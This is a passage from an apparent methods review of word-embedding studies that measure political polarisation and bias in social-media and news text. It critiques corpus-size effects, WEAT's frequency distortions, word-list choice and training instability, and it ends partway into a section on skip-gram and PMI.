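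## Embeddings trained on social media posts and comments

Social media give researchers large amounts of political writing by ordinary people as well as by politicians. Platforms rarely record their users' politics, so researchers usually infer a writer's side from the forum, the hashtags or the accounts the writer retweets. The collections of posts vary greatly in size, and in some studies size affects the results more than politics does.

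### Translating between CNN's and Fox's commenters

KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, collected 86.6 million comments by 6.5 million users on the YouTube videos of four American news networks: CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and the small conservative channel One America News Network (OANN). They treated the comments under each network's videos as a separate language and applied a method for translating between languages. Most words should translate to themselves, as "grape" does, so the exceptions are the words of interest.

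For each comparison they cut the collections to equal size and trained a FastText model on each. To align two models they used stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", which should mean the same to everyone. An algorithm finds the rotation *W* that brings the stopwords' vectors in the CNN space as close as possible to their vectors in the Fox space. The same rotation then moves every other CNN word, and the word's translation is whichever Fox word lies nearest:

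$$\text{translate}(w)=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos(W x_w,\ y_v)$$

Here *x* is a vector from the CNN space and *y* is a vector from the Fox space. Suppose the rotation puts CNN's "solar" at (4, 3), and the Fox space has "solar" at (0, 5) and "fossil" at (3, 4). CNN's "solar" then has a cosine of 0.60 with Fox's "solar" and 0.96 with Fox's "fossil", so it translates to "fossil". KhudaBukhsh and colleagues give this word pair as an example and suggest that the two groups hold nearly opposite views on energy.

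The mismatched pairs are of several kinds:

| Under CNN's videos | Under Fox's videos | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "pelosi" | "pelousy" | one politician, the second name an insult |
| "allegations" | "accusations" | near-synonyms |
| "tapper" | "hannity" | presenters at rival networks |
| "socialism" | "capitalism" | opposed ideologies |
| "kkk" | "blm" | groups that commenters on each side call terrorists |

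Among three-word phrases, "black lives matter" translated to "all lives matter". The pair "mask" and "muzzle" comes from comparing two conservative audiences, Fox's and OANN's. In a random sample of 100 mismatched pairs, 23 were near-synonyms and 3 were spelling errors, so roughly a quarter of the mismatches are weak evidence of political differences.

The similarity of two "languages" is the share of the 5,000 most common words, excluding stopwords, that translate to themselves. Each word is scored all or nothing, so a word whose cosine is 0.81 with its counterpart and 0.80 with another word counts as shared, but it would count as a mismatch if the first cosine were 0.02 lower. "Democrats" and "republicans" are especially easy to swap because their vectors are usually close together. Picking the nearest word can therefore make a small difference between vectors look like a reversal of meaning.

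### How the amount of text changes the result

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues first compared the three large networks for 2020. They then added OANN, which had far fewer comments, and cut the other collections to its size:

| Translation | Three large networks | All cut to OANN's size |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to Fox | 90.2% | 61.1% |
| CNN to MSNBC | 94.2% | 62.0% |
| Fox to MSNBC | 88.7% | 53.2% |
| Fox to OANN | – | 52.7% |
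| CNN to OANN | – | 42.2% |

The similarity between CNN's and Fox's commenters fell by 29 percentage points even though the commenters' politics had not changed. With less text, the vectors are noisier and less likely to land nearest their counterparts. The list of 5,000 words also changed somewhat because it now drew on OANN's comments too. A figure such as 90% is therefore informative only when compared with figures from collections of the same size.

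Even these results are harder to interpret with less text. CNN's commenters were 4.0 points closer to MSNBC's than to Fox's in the large collections, but only 0.9 points closer in the small ones. The larger gap is well outside the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of about one point or less. Splitting CNN's comments at random into two halves and translating between them would give a useful measure of how similar the comments are to themselves, but the published tables leave that comparison blank.

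When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues added replies to the 2019 comments, the similarity of CNN and Fox rose from 89.3% to 92.5%, and that of CNN and MSNBC rose by about as much, from 90.6% to 94.0%. The extra text alone could also explain both increases, although the researchers had expected CNN and Fox to become more similar because people often reply in order to disagree, which mixes the two sides.

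Fox and MSNBC were the furthest apart of the three large networks in every tabulated year from 2018 to 2020. CNN's position between them is less certain. In 2018 its commenters were slightly closer to Fox's (87.7%) than to MSNBC's (86.1%). The same was true of the 2020 data when KhudaBukhsh and colleagues assigned each user only to the network where that user commented most (84.3% against 82.0%). They think this filter split liberal users between CNN and MSNBC.

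These results measure the language of members of the public who comment on the networks' videos, not the language of the networks themselves. Some people comment on a video because they dislike it. From 2017 on, likes and dislikes were more evenly balanced on CNN's videos than on those of the other three networks, so CNN's commenters are probably politically mixed. An embedding can therefore reflect their comments accurately and still be a poor guide to CNN's reporting.

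### The South American protests of 2019

In *Exploring Polarization of Users Behavior on Twitter*, Villa-Cox, Zeng and Carley (2021) applied the translation method to Spanish tweets about the protests of late 2019 in Ecuador, Chile, Bolivia and Colombia. The study extended the method to another language and platform, but it was not an independent replication because KhudaBukhsh was a co-author. They sorted users into supporters and opponents of each government by their hashtags and by the politicians they retweeted. Among users who could be labeled by both hashtags and retweets, the two labels conflicted in 13% to 17% of cases.

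The two sides were most alike in Chile, where 63.1% of words translated to themselves, followed by Colombia (57.1%), Ecuador (56.0%) and Bolivia (49.9%). In Ecuador, one side's informal word for the police translated to the other side's word for vandals. In Bolivia, a word for coup plotter translated to "fascist". Villa-Cox and colleagues cut the collections to about the same size, so the ranking of the countries is more informative than the percentages. The gap between these percentages and the YouTube study's 90% does not show that South Americans were more divided than American news audiences.

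Comparisons between countries provide a rough yardstick. Colombians and Ecuadorians on the same side of the conflict had a similarity of 49.9%, exactly as low as Bolivia's two opposing sides. Local slang, names and events can thus separate two groups as much as a political crisis does. (For this pair of countries the paper gives identical figures for both political sides, so one of them may be a copying error.)

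The individual translations still contain political information. Bolivia was the only one of the four countries with a left-wing government, and therefore the only one with mainly right-wing protesters. "Neoliberalism" translated to "communism" between Bolivian protesters and those in the other countries. "Socialist" translated to itself between protesters in Ecuador and Chile, whose movements had similar aims.

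### Politicians' tweets and a bias score of 0.97

Unequal amounts of text cause more trouble when researchers compare groups without first cutting each group's text to the same length. Gordon and colleagues trained separate embeddings on the tweets of six groups of American politicians and used their 20 hand-matched word pairs to find a political axis in each. They then calculated a score that Bolukbasi and colleagues had devised for gender bias. The score is essentially the average absolute cosine between supposedly neutral words and the axis, so it lies between 0 and 1.

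| Group | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Republican presidential candidates | 4 | 3,821 |
| Democratic presidential candidates | 25 | 64,892 |
| Republican senators | 53 | 136,653 |
| Democratic senators | 47 | 129,803 |
| Republican members of the House | 201 | 363,772 |
| Democratic members of the House | 246 | 495,036 |

The Republican candidates scored 0.97, by far the highest of the six groups, which Gordon and colleagues attribute to Donald Trump's tweets. They had expected presidential candidates to score higher than other politicians of the same party, because extreme views can help a campaign, and this was generally the case. But in both parties the candidates also had the fewest tweets. House Democrats posted about 130 times as many as the Republican candidates.

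A score of 0.97 means that the vectors for nearly all the words tested are almost parallel to the political axis. This is more likely to come from too little training data than from partisanship, since no politician's language is that partisan. The 3,821 tweets, perhaps 80,000 words, are probably too few to train an embedding with 100 numbers per word. After so little training, the vectors can all point in roughly the same direction and differ mainly in length. For example, if "republicans" is at (6, 6) and "democrats" at (3, 3), the axis between them is (3, 3), and every other word on that diagonal scores exactly 1.

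Gordon and colleagues don't report scores for groups of equal size. One could draw 3,821 tweets at random from each of the other groups, train new models and recalculate the scores. If House Democrats then also scored close to 0.97, the score would not be evidence of anything particular to Trump. Without such a test, the score is not good evidence that the candidates' tweets were more partisan, let alone that the embedding amplified their partisanship.

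The comparison of "immigrant" is more reliable because it used tweets from all of each party's accounts, roughly half a million Republican tweets and almost 700,000 Democratic ones. The nearest words included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder" in the Republican embedding, and "refugees", "undocumented" and "indefinitely" in the Democratic one.

### Hashtags as party labels

Xiao and colleagues reserved one number in each vector for politics. They scored each tweet by taking a weighted average of this number over its hashtags, nouns and noun phrases, and trained the model on about a million tweets to predict the author's party. A further training task pushed political information out of the rest of the vector.

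The result measures who uses a term, which can differ from the attitude the term expresses. The most conservative hashtags included #va10, #ia03 and #wa04, which refer to congressional districts. Some tweets with #va10 were about a forum that a local Republican party hosted. The most liberal hashtags included #trumpcare, a name for a Republican health plan. #alllivesmatter began as a retort to #blacklivesmatter, but Xiao and colleagues found both on the liberal side. They suggest that #bluelivesmatter had largely replaced #alllivesmatter as the retort, and that #alllivesmatter now often appeared in posts about animal rights.

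The model identified the party correctly for 83% of politicians' tweets it had not seen in training, but only 65% of tweets by other people who stated their politics. For whole accounts, where errors in single tweets partly cancel out, accuracy was 99% for politicians and 86% for the others. The accuracy of a classifier using ordinary skip-gram vectors fell similarly, from 77% of politicians' tweets to 58% of the others' tweets. Much of what distinguishes the two parties' politicians on Twitter evidently does not distinguish their voters.

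The method also limits what the scores can show about amplification. An ordinary embedding picks up politics as a by-product of learning which words occur together, but Xiao and colleagues' model is trained to separate the parties. A hashtag may therefore get a large score because it helps tell the parties apart, even if its use in the tweets is not equally one-sided.

### Reddit forums over fifteen years

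More recent work uses Reddit, where users gather in forums by subject or outlook. Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026), in *When Words Divide*, compared two left-leaning forums with two right-leaning ones from 2008 to 2023. Instead of aligning two separate spaces, they labeled 850 political words by side, so that "patriot" became "patriot_D" in left-leaning forums and "patriot_R" in right-leaning ones. They then trained one word2vec model on the combined text for each of 11 periods and measured how far apart the two versions of each word were:

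$$\text{divergence}(w)=1-\cos(w_D,w_R)$$

In the master's thesis behind the article, Yitzchak (2026) first aligned separate spaces, but this produced a list full of irrelevant words, such as "wikipedia" and various names. To interpret the differences, Yitzchak looked up each word's nearest neighbours in separate models of the two communities, which needs no alignment. "MAGA" was close to "beanie", "merch" and "t-shirt" on the right, and to "cult", "zombies" and "qanon" on the left. "Activist" was near "agitator" and "extremist" on the right, and near "organizer" and "founder" on the left.

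Other words have different neighbours because the two sides are discussing different events. On the left, the neighbours of "rioters" included "capitol" and "storming", from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. On the right, they included "looters" and "blm/antifa", from the 2020 protests. Both groups may mean the same thing by "rioters" and disagree only about who counts as one.

Over time, the two versions of 119 words moved further apart, and those of only 5 moved closer together. Another 566 words showed no significant trend, and the rest appeared too rarely to test. Testing 690 words at the 5% level would produce about 17 trends in each direction by chance, so 119 is far more than chance would explain if the tests were independent. Yitzchak and colleagues conclude that the two communities' language became more polarised.

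However, growth in the amount of text could produce the same pattern. The left-leaning forums supplied only about 38,000 words for 2008 to 2011 combined, but more than a million a year from 2020 to 2022. Vectors trained on so little text are unreliable, and as they improve, the measured divergence may drift in the same direction for many words at once. Yitzchak and colleagues state that their results hold even though the right-leaning forums had about ten times as much text overall, but this does not address the growth of both sides' text over time. Training on the same number of words in every period would control for that growth.

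The labels themselves may also add to the divergence. Suppose both communities write "illegal immigrants" in the same way. If both words are on the list, the training text contains "illegal_R immigrants_R" for one community and "illegal_D immigrants_D" for the other, so the two versions of "immigrants" have different neighbours even though the writers chose the same words. Because the window covers only two words on each side, a single labeled neighbour matters quite a lot, and the effect would be larger in discussions with more political vocabulary. This would be amplification caused by the preparation of the text before training. Labeling only one word at a time would show how large the effect is.

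### Starting from a pretrained model

Another way to deal with a small collection is to start with an embedding already trained on other text. Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, using messages from Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. They had about 556,000 user messages from 7 Republican-aligned servers and 521,000 from 9 Democratic-aligned ones, and divided each party's messages into three phases of the campaign. They started each model from word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, web pages and film subtitles, continued the training on one party's messages, and compared words such as "capitalism" and "feminism" using a version of WEAT.

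Continued training on a small corpus can weaken a partisan association that is clearly present in the text, which is the opposite of the risk with Reddit. A word that appears only a few times in the messages barely moves from its starting vector, which is the same for both parties. The models will then understate the difference between the parties, and both will keep any slant in the starting vectors. The scores are also sensitive to the choice of reference words, because Buzelin and colleagues used only three positive and three negative words for each target.

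Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, ran pretrained BERT, with no further training on political text, over Reddit comments from 2013 to 2019. They averaged its vectors for each of about 1,000 political terms in each forum. Because the model was the same for every forum, differences between the averages had to come from the sentences containing the terms.

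Hofmann and colleagues looked for the political part of these vectors using a network that links forums with many users in common. They trained a second model to predict the links from the vectors, with a penalty for every dimension it used. Depending on the year, between 6 and 19 of BERT's 768 dimensions predicted the links almost as well as the full set. The average score was 0.69 with the selected dimensions and 0.70 with all of them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even the full vectors predict the links only moderately well.

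The selected dimensions captured oppositions such as "moral" and "immoral" or "biased" and "impartial" better than those such as "north" and "south". Until 2016, they also separated left from right. A classifier that used only these dimensions could tell a socialist forum from a conservative one with 95% accuracy in 2013 and 90% in 2016, but only 62% in 2019. With the full vectors, its accuracy in 2019 was 84%, so the two forums still used language differently.

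Hofmann and colleagues argue that Reddit had become divided mainly between supporters and opponents of Trump. After 2016, the selected dimensions separated a pro-Trump forum from an anti-Trump one. A study with a fixed left-right axis could have mistaken this change for a decline in polarisation.

### From television to Twitter

Social media users also repeat and answer what they see elsewhere, so an embedding trained on tweets may contain the slant of television news at second hand. For *Same Words, Different Meanings*, Ding, Horning and Rho tested whether the difference between CNN's and Fox's language predicts a later difference on Twitter. They searched the captions of both channels from 2010 to 2020 for nine terms, including "racism", "police" and "immigration", and computed a BERT vector for every occurrence. Their measure for each term is the average distance between all CNN vectors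 *c* and all Fox vectors *f*:

$$SP=\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j}\big[1-\cos(c_i,f_j)\big]$$

The distance rose sharply after 2015. For "police", it went from 0.12 in 2014 to 0.57 in 2020. But this measure also rises when both channels use a word in more varied ways. Suppose each channel uses "police" half the time in a sense with vector (1, 0) and half the time in one with vector (0, 1). The average distance between the channels is 0.5, even though they use the word identically. Subtracting the average distance within each channel would correct for this.

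A classifier provides better evidence that the channels did differ in 2020. It identified the channel a passage came from with 75% accuracy on average, and 83% for passages about the police. In passages on immigration, "illegal", "laws" and "enforcement" predicted Fox, while "racist", "parents" and "family" predicted CNN.

To compare television with Twitter, Ding and colleagues collected 131,627 tweets that mentioned or replied to one of the channels. They applied a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what its own past provides. They report that differences on television predicted differences on Twitter two to three months later for "racism", "racist", "immigration" and "immigrant". For "climate change" and "global warming", differences on Twitter predicted differences on television, and for "blacklivesmatter" each predicted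 the other. They found no effect in either direction for "police" or "health care".

The evidence for these links is weak. All the tweets came from people who followed both channels, so the study compares replies to CNN with replies to Fox, not two partisan groups. It had only about 55 tweets per term, channel and month. Ding and colleagues ran 18 tests with lags of up to 12 months, and none of the results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

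Some of the reported *p*-values also don't match their F values. For "racism", the paper gives an F value of 1.70 with a lag of two months and a *p*-value of 0.04. With 132 months of data, that F value should correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.19. By the same calculation, the results for "immigration", "immigrant" and "global warming" are not significant either. Only the results for "racist" and "climate change" and the two for "blacklivesmatter" remain significant.

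Even a solid Granger result would show only that one series helps to predict the other. A police killing or an election can change the language of both television and Twitter, and if one changes first, it will appear to influence the other.

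## How much of the measured slant is measurement error

Two embeddings trained on different newspapers will differ even if the newspapers have the same politics. The training method, the word lists and the random numbers used in training all affect the measured slant. Researchers can estimate how much by varying these factors while keeping the text fixed.

### Four methods applied to the same articles

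For *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver and colleagues collected 520,798 articles from 47 American outlets, covering 2010 to 2021. Ratings from AllSides put 19 of the outlets in a liberal group, 10 in a neutral group and 18 in a conservative group. The researchers then made embeddings of each group's articles in four ways:

- **Word2vec**, trained from scratch on each group's articles.
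- **A frequency-agnostic network**, also trained from scratch. A second network tries to guess from each vector whether the word is rare or common, and the first learns to make this guess fail.
- **Fine-tuned BERT**, which continues BERT's training on the articles and then computes a vector for each word on its own, without a sentence.
- **Averaged BERT**, which leaves BERT unchanged and averages a word's vectors over the sentences that contain it.

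These WEAT scores measure social bias rather than attitudes to parties. A positive score indicates bias against women relative to men, African-American names relative to European-American names, or Islam relative to Christianity.

| Bias | Method | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Word2vec | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
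| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| | Averaged BERT | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Ethnicity | Word2vec | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| | Averaged BERT | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Religion | Word2vec | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.02 |
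| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.87 | 1.24 | 0.44 | −0.43 |
| | Averaged BERT | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

(The differences in the last column come from the unrounded scores.)

Psychologists have found that conservatives report more prejudice against groups that challenge traditional values, and that liberals tend to value social equality more. Spliethöver and colleagues therefore expected the conservative articles to score highest and the liberal ones lowest, with the neutral ones in between. (One passage of the paper reverses the signs, but this is how they interpret the results.) Only 2 of the 12 rows have this order, the number expected by chance, since three scores can fall in six orders. Both rows come from averaged BERT, where the gaps are tiny.

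The choice of embedding method affected WEAT scores more than the politics of the articles did. Two methods applied to the same articles gave scores that differed by 0.45 on average, whereas the scores for liberal and conservative articles analysed with the same method differed by 0.20. WEAT scores therefore can't be compared between studies that made their embeddings differently.

Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that the standard method, word2vec, fits the psychological literature poorly. In the table, it is the worst of the four methods only for religion, where its scores are in the wrong direction. For gender and ethnicity, it has the second-largest gap in the expected direction. A separate test provides stronger evidence against word2vec by comparing the similarity of word pairs in each embedding with people's ratings of their similarity. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.07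 for word2vec, 0.25 to 0.48 for fine-tuned BERT, 0.46 to 0.57 for the frequency-agnostic network, and 0.62 to 0.77 for averaged BERT.

A correlation near zero means that the word2vec vectors contained almost no information about meaning, so their WEAT scores may be mostly noise. If each word list had 25 words and the vectors were meaningless, WEAT scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The gap between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so chance alone could easily produce the gap of 0.38 for gender.

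The researchers' suggestion that word2vec had too little text is doubtful. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) got sensible results from about six million words of *New York Times* sports reporting. In their GloVe vectors, the words closest to "marijuana" included "cocaine", "smoking" and "steroid". The 285,398 liberal articles must contain far more text than the sports reporting did, so a fault in the training or the scoring seems at least as likely.

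The benchmark is based on psychological studies of people, and an outlet need not share the prejudices of the people who vote for the party it favours. The collection also includes articles on every subject, so much of the text may be about sport or weather. The studies predict only which group should score higher, not by how much. Spliethöver and colleagues nevertheless treat a larger gap as a sign of accuracy, up to the maximum possible gap of 4, so a method that exaggerated a small real difference would be rated above one that reproduced it correctly.

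Averaged BERT's vectors scored by far the highest on the similarity test, but they showed almost no difference in social bias between liberal and conservative articles. The articles may contain similar bias, or what BERT learned from its original training text may hide the difference.

### How WEAT can find bias in an unbiased word

WEAT would have problems even if the vectors were perfect. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved this for embeddings that reproduce the statistics of their corpus exactly. In such a skip-gram embedding, the dot product of two vectors depends on the PMI of the two words. A word *w* is therefore unbiased between two names *x* and *y* if its dot products with them are equal. But WEAT compares cosines, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors:

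$$\cos(w,x)-\cos(w,y)=\frac{1}{|w|}\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{|x|}-\frac{w\cdot y}{|y|}\right)$$

According to earlier research that Ethayarajh and colleagues cite, the squared length of a word's vector changes in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. If *w* is unbiased but has some association with the names, the difference above is zero only when *x* and *y* are equally common.

Suppose a newspaper mentions Senator Adams 100,000 times and Senator Baker 1,000 times, and the squared length of a vector rises by 2.5 with each tenfold increase in frequency. If Baker's vector has length 2, its squared length is 4, so Adams's is 9 and the length is 3. The newspaper treats the two senators alike, so each word has the same dot product with both names. "Corrupt" has a higher one than "honest" because newspapers write about corruption whenever they write about politicians. Let the vectors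 for "corrupt" and "honest" both have length 2:

| Word | Dot product with each name | Cosine with "adams" | Cosine with "baker" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupt | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| honest | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Baker is 0.15 closer than Adams to "corrupt" but only 0.05 closer to "honest". A researcher would conclude that the newspaper is biased against Baker, even though the only difference is that it mentions Baker less often. If common words had shorter vectors instead, the error would make the newspaper look biased against Adams.

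Differences in word frequency can distort a bias score. This often goes unnoticed with gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. But a president's name may appear hundreds of times as often as a senator's, and the imbalance reverses when the other party wins the White House. The score could then change even if a newspaper's tone did not.

The example also shows another flaw. WEAT divides the gap between the two differences, 0.10, by their standard deviation, 0.05, so the effect size is 2, the largest possible. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this always happens when each list contains a single word, however small the differences are. (Some versions of the standard deviation divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives 1.41, but this too is the same for every pair.)

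It is easy to get any result one wants by choosing the attribute words. In one embedding, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both effect sizes were 2, and both *p*-values were 0. The *p*-value can be zero because two words can be assigned to two lists in only two ways, and the test appears to count only assignments that give a strictly larger gap than the one observed.

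Longer lists remove this extreme case, but the significance test still ignores how much text each association is based on, so an association based on 5 sentences counts as much as one based on 5,000. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement measure, RIPA, which doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector.

### Word frequency in real embeddings

The proof assumes perfect vectors, but experiments have found similar errors in ordinary ones. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Rosati and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on the English Wikipedia and measured whether each word was closer to female or male words. Common words tended to be closer to male words with both methods, and rare words tended to be closer to female words with GloVe.

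To find out whether the text was responsible, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and trained new embeddings. Every word kept its frequency but had random neighbours. The common words still looked male, probably because male words are more common than female ones ("he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million) and the vectors encode frequency as well as meaning. A measure based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards male throughout. They expect the same problem with other word lists whenever the two sides differ in frequency.

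In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2023) randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. Random deletion leaves the typical contexts of "he" unchanged, so the bias of other words should have stayed roughly the same. But when "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" in GloVe.

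The size and direction of the error depended on the training method. In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever of "he" and "she" was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. In skip-gram, the error mainly affected common words. In FastText, words of all frequencies shifted in the same direction. Because of these differences, a simple correction that works for every embedding seems unlikely. The researchers found similar errors when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor". The same kind of imbalance arises naturally when a newspaper writes ten times as much about the governing party as about the opposition.

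These errors can produce results that look convincing. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to measure how much more closely Black names than White names lay to unpleasant words in each area. The score correlated with all five of the paper's measures of racial attitudes and segregation, and the correlations remained significant after controls for poverty, education, population and region.

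But three of the five correlations had the wrong sign. Areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment, for instance, had less anti-Black bias as measured by WEAT. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings place words of similar frequency near one another. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare, so they end up closer to negative words. After the researchers controlled for the relative frequency of Black names, none of the correlations was significant.

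They call the measured bias a complete artefact, which goes somewhat beyond their results. The coefficient for residential segregation was significant at −0.12 with the ordinary controls, and it was still −0.12 with the control for name frequency, though no longer significant. The other four coefficients fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 in absolute size, so name frequency probably explains most of the pattern.

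If a newspaper rarely mentions a minor party or a little-known challenger, their names may end up near negative words in the embedding because negative words are also rarer than positive ones. This could happen even if every article about the party or challenger is friendly.

### The choice of words

Researchers also have to choose a list of words to stand for each group and each attribute. For *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 such lists from 18 well-known papers on bias. In seven of the papers, the researchers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and in five they picked the words by hand.

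Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by measuring how close six published lists of words for women were to unpleasant words in two sets of book reviews. The results for reviews of romance novels were similar for all six lists, but those for history and biography varied widely. The measured difference between the two sets therefore ranged from almost none to large, depending on the list.

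Some lists also contain words that can measure something other than attitude. One list of unpleasant words includes "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If a newspaper praises a party's plan to reduce poverty, the party would appear closer to "unpleasant" on such a list. The words chosen to represent a group can also affect the result. A liberal outlet may write "immigrant" where a conservative one writes "alien", so a list with only one of these words misses much of what the other outlet publishes about the group. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their unexpected results.

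Methods that combine word pairs into an axis also depend on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno found that the usual gender pairs, such as "man" and "woman", gave one dominant direction, which disappeared when they paired the same words at random. With pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", random pairing gave a main direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the original pairs. The same test would be useful for hand-matched political pairs such as "hoax" and "investigation". If random pairing gives an equally dominant direction, the pairs probably don't define a political axis.

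### Training the same model again

Even with the same text and the same word lists, two training runs give different vectors. Antoniak and Mimno measured this variation with six collections of newspaper articles, Reddit posts and court opinions. They trained 50 models for each combination of collection, algorithm and condition. The three conditions were the original documents, the same documents in shuffled order, and a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement, so some documents appear several times and others not at all.

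Shuffling the order added little variation, but the bootstrap added much more. The opinions of one US federal appeals court gave these results for the words closest to "pregnancy" in skip-gram models trained on three bootstrap samples:

| Sample | Some of the ten closest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | "viability", "abortion", "fetus" |
| 5 | "surgery", "incarceration", "visit" |
| 7 | "abdomen", "stepfather", "groin" |

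Antoniak and Mimno list the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in each of seven samples of court opinions, and none of the ten words from the first sample appears in all seven lists. A reader might conclude from the first list that the judges connect pregnancy with abortion, and from the second that they connect it with prison. The court opinions contain about 20 million words, roughly 250 times as many as the Republican presidential candidates' tweets that gave the bias score of 0.97.

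The variation was greater for smaller collections and for longer documents. A long document can contain many uses of a word that is rare elsewhere, such as a defendant's name, so leaving that document out removes most of the evidence about the word. A newspaper's long investigation of one politician could have the same effect. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over bootstrap samples and found that about 20 were enough.

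In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) calculate a margin of error for each GloVe vector without retraining the model. They treat a word's vector as the result of a regression on its co-occurrence counts, so the margin is wider when the word has fewer neighbours or when the vector fits its counts badly. The basic formula works only if a word has more distinct neighbours than its vector has numbers, so it fails for a nickname that appears next to only 200 different words if its vector has 300 numbers.

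This margin of error measures a different kind of uncertainty from the bootstrap. If many articles use a rare word in the same way, it will look stable in the bootstrap because every sample contains similar evidence, but its vector may still fit the counts poorly. A common word that appears in only a few articles will look unstable even if its vector fits the counts well. Vallebueno and colleagues cite the comparison of Wikipedia, Conservapedia and RationalWiki as a study that used fairly small corpora without estimating this uncertainty.

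### Checks for a comparison of partisan models

Noise pushes vectors apart, so it can look like disagreement. If a word has the same meaning in two newspapers, but random error moves its vector by 0.3 in each model, in unrelated directions, the two vectors will be about 0.42 apart. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, warn of bias in comparisons of average group vectors too. Smaller samples are noisier, as with the comments on CNN's and Fox's videos, so researchers should compare models only if they were trained on the same amount of text, preferably a large amount. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) cites earlier work that found larger corpora gave more stable embeddings.

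Equal samples and repeated runs do not remove all measurement error, however. Van Loon and colleagues used 500,000 tweets from every area and averaged five runs, but word frequency still distorted their results. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing word lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the frequencies match. Duplication has a drawback in political text, because it also repeats whatever else those documents contain. A simpler check is to report how often each outlet uses the words on each side of the comparison, and to test whether the slant scores vary with those frequencies.

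The choice of word lists needs a similar test, in which a study repeats its analysis with several lists for the same concept and publishes all the results. If a newspaper looks hostile to a party with one list and neutral with four others, the first result probably reflects that list more than the newspaper.

Shuffling the outlets' political labels shows how large a difference could arise by chance. The researcher assigns the labels "left" and "right" to outlets at random, trains new models on the regrouped articles and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If the real difference isn't due to chance, it should be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole outlets is better than shuffling articles, because two outlets can differ in house style without differing in politics, but it requires enough outlets. Six outlets can be divided into a left and a right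 group of three in only 20 ways, so a one-sided *p*-value can't be lower than 0.05. Shuffling also can't show which group is slanted, because that requires a neutral point.

Finally, a study can count words directly. Valentini and colleagues compare how likely a word is to appear near each side:

$$\text{bias}=\log\frac{P(\text{corrupt}\mid\text{adams})}{P(\text{corrupt}\mid\text{baker})}$$

If "corrupt" appears near 2,000 of the 100,000 mentions of Adams and 20 of the 1,000 mentions of Baker, both probabilities are 2% and the bias is zero, despite the unequal totals. Counting misses synonyms such as "crooked" unless the researcher adds them to the list, but it makes the uncertainty easy to see. With only 20 cases, the underlying rate for Baker could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%.

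## Comparing the vectors with the word counts they were trained on

Word counts also allow a direct test for amplification. For skip-gram, one can calculate how strong an association in the vectors should be from the word counts in the source corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for 432 words, but they studied gender, so their results apply to politics only by analogy.

### The table of PMI values behind skip-gram

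Skip-gram's vectors approximate a table of word counts, although the model never builds one. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* by working out what training does to a single pair of words. Skip-gram gives each word a word vector *w*, used when it is the target, and a context vector *c*, used when it is a neighbour. Training raises σ(*w*·*c*) for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

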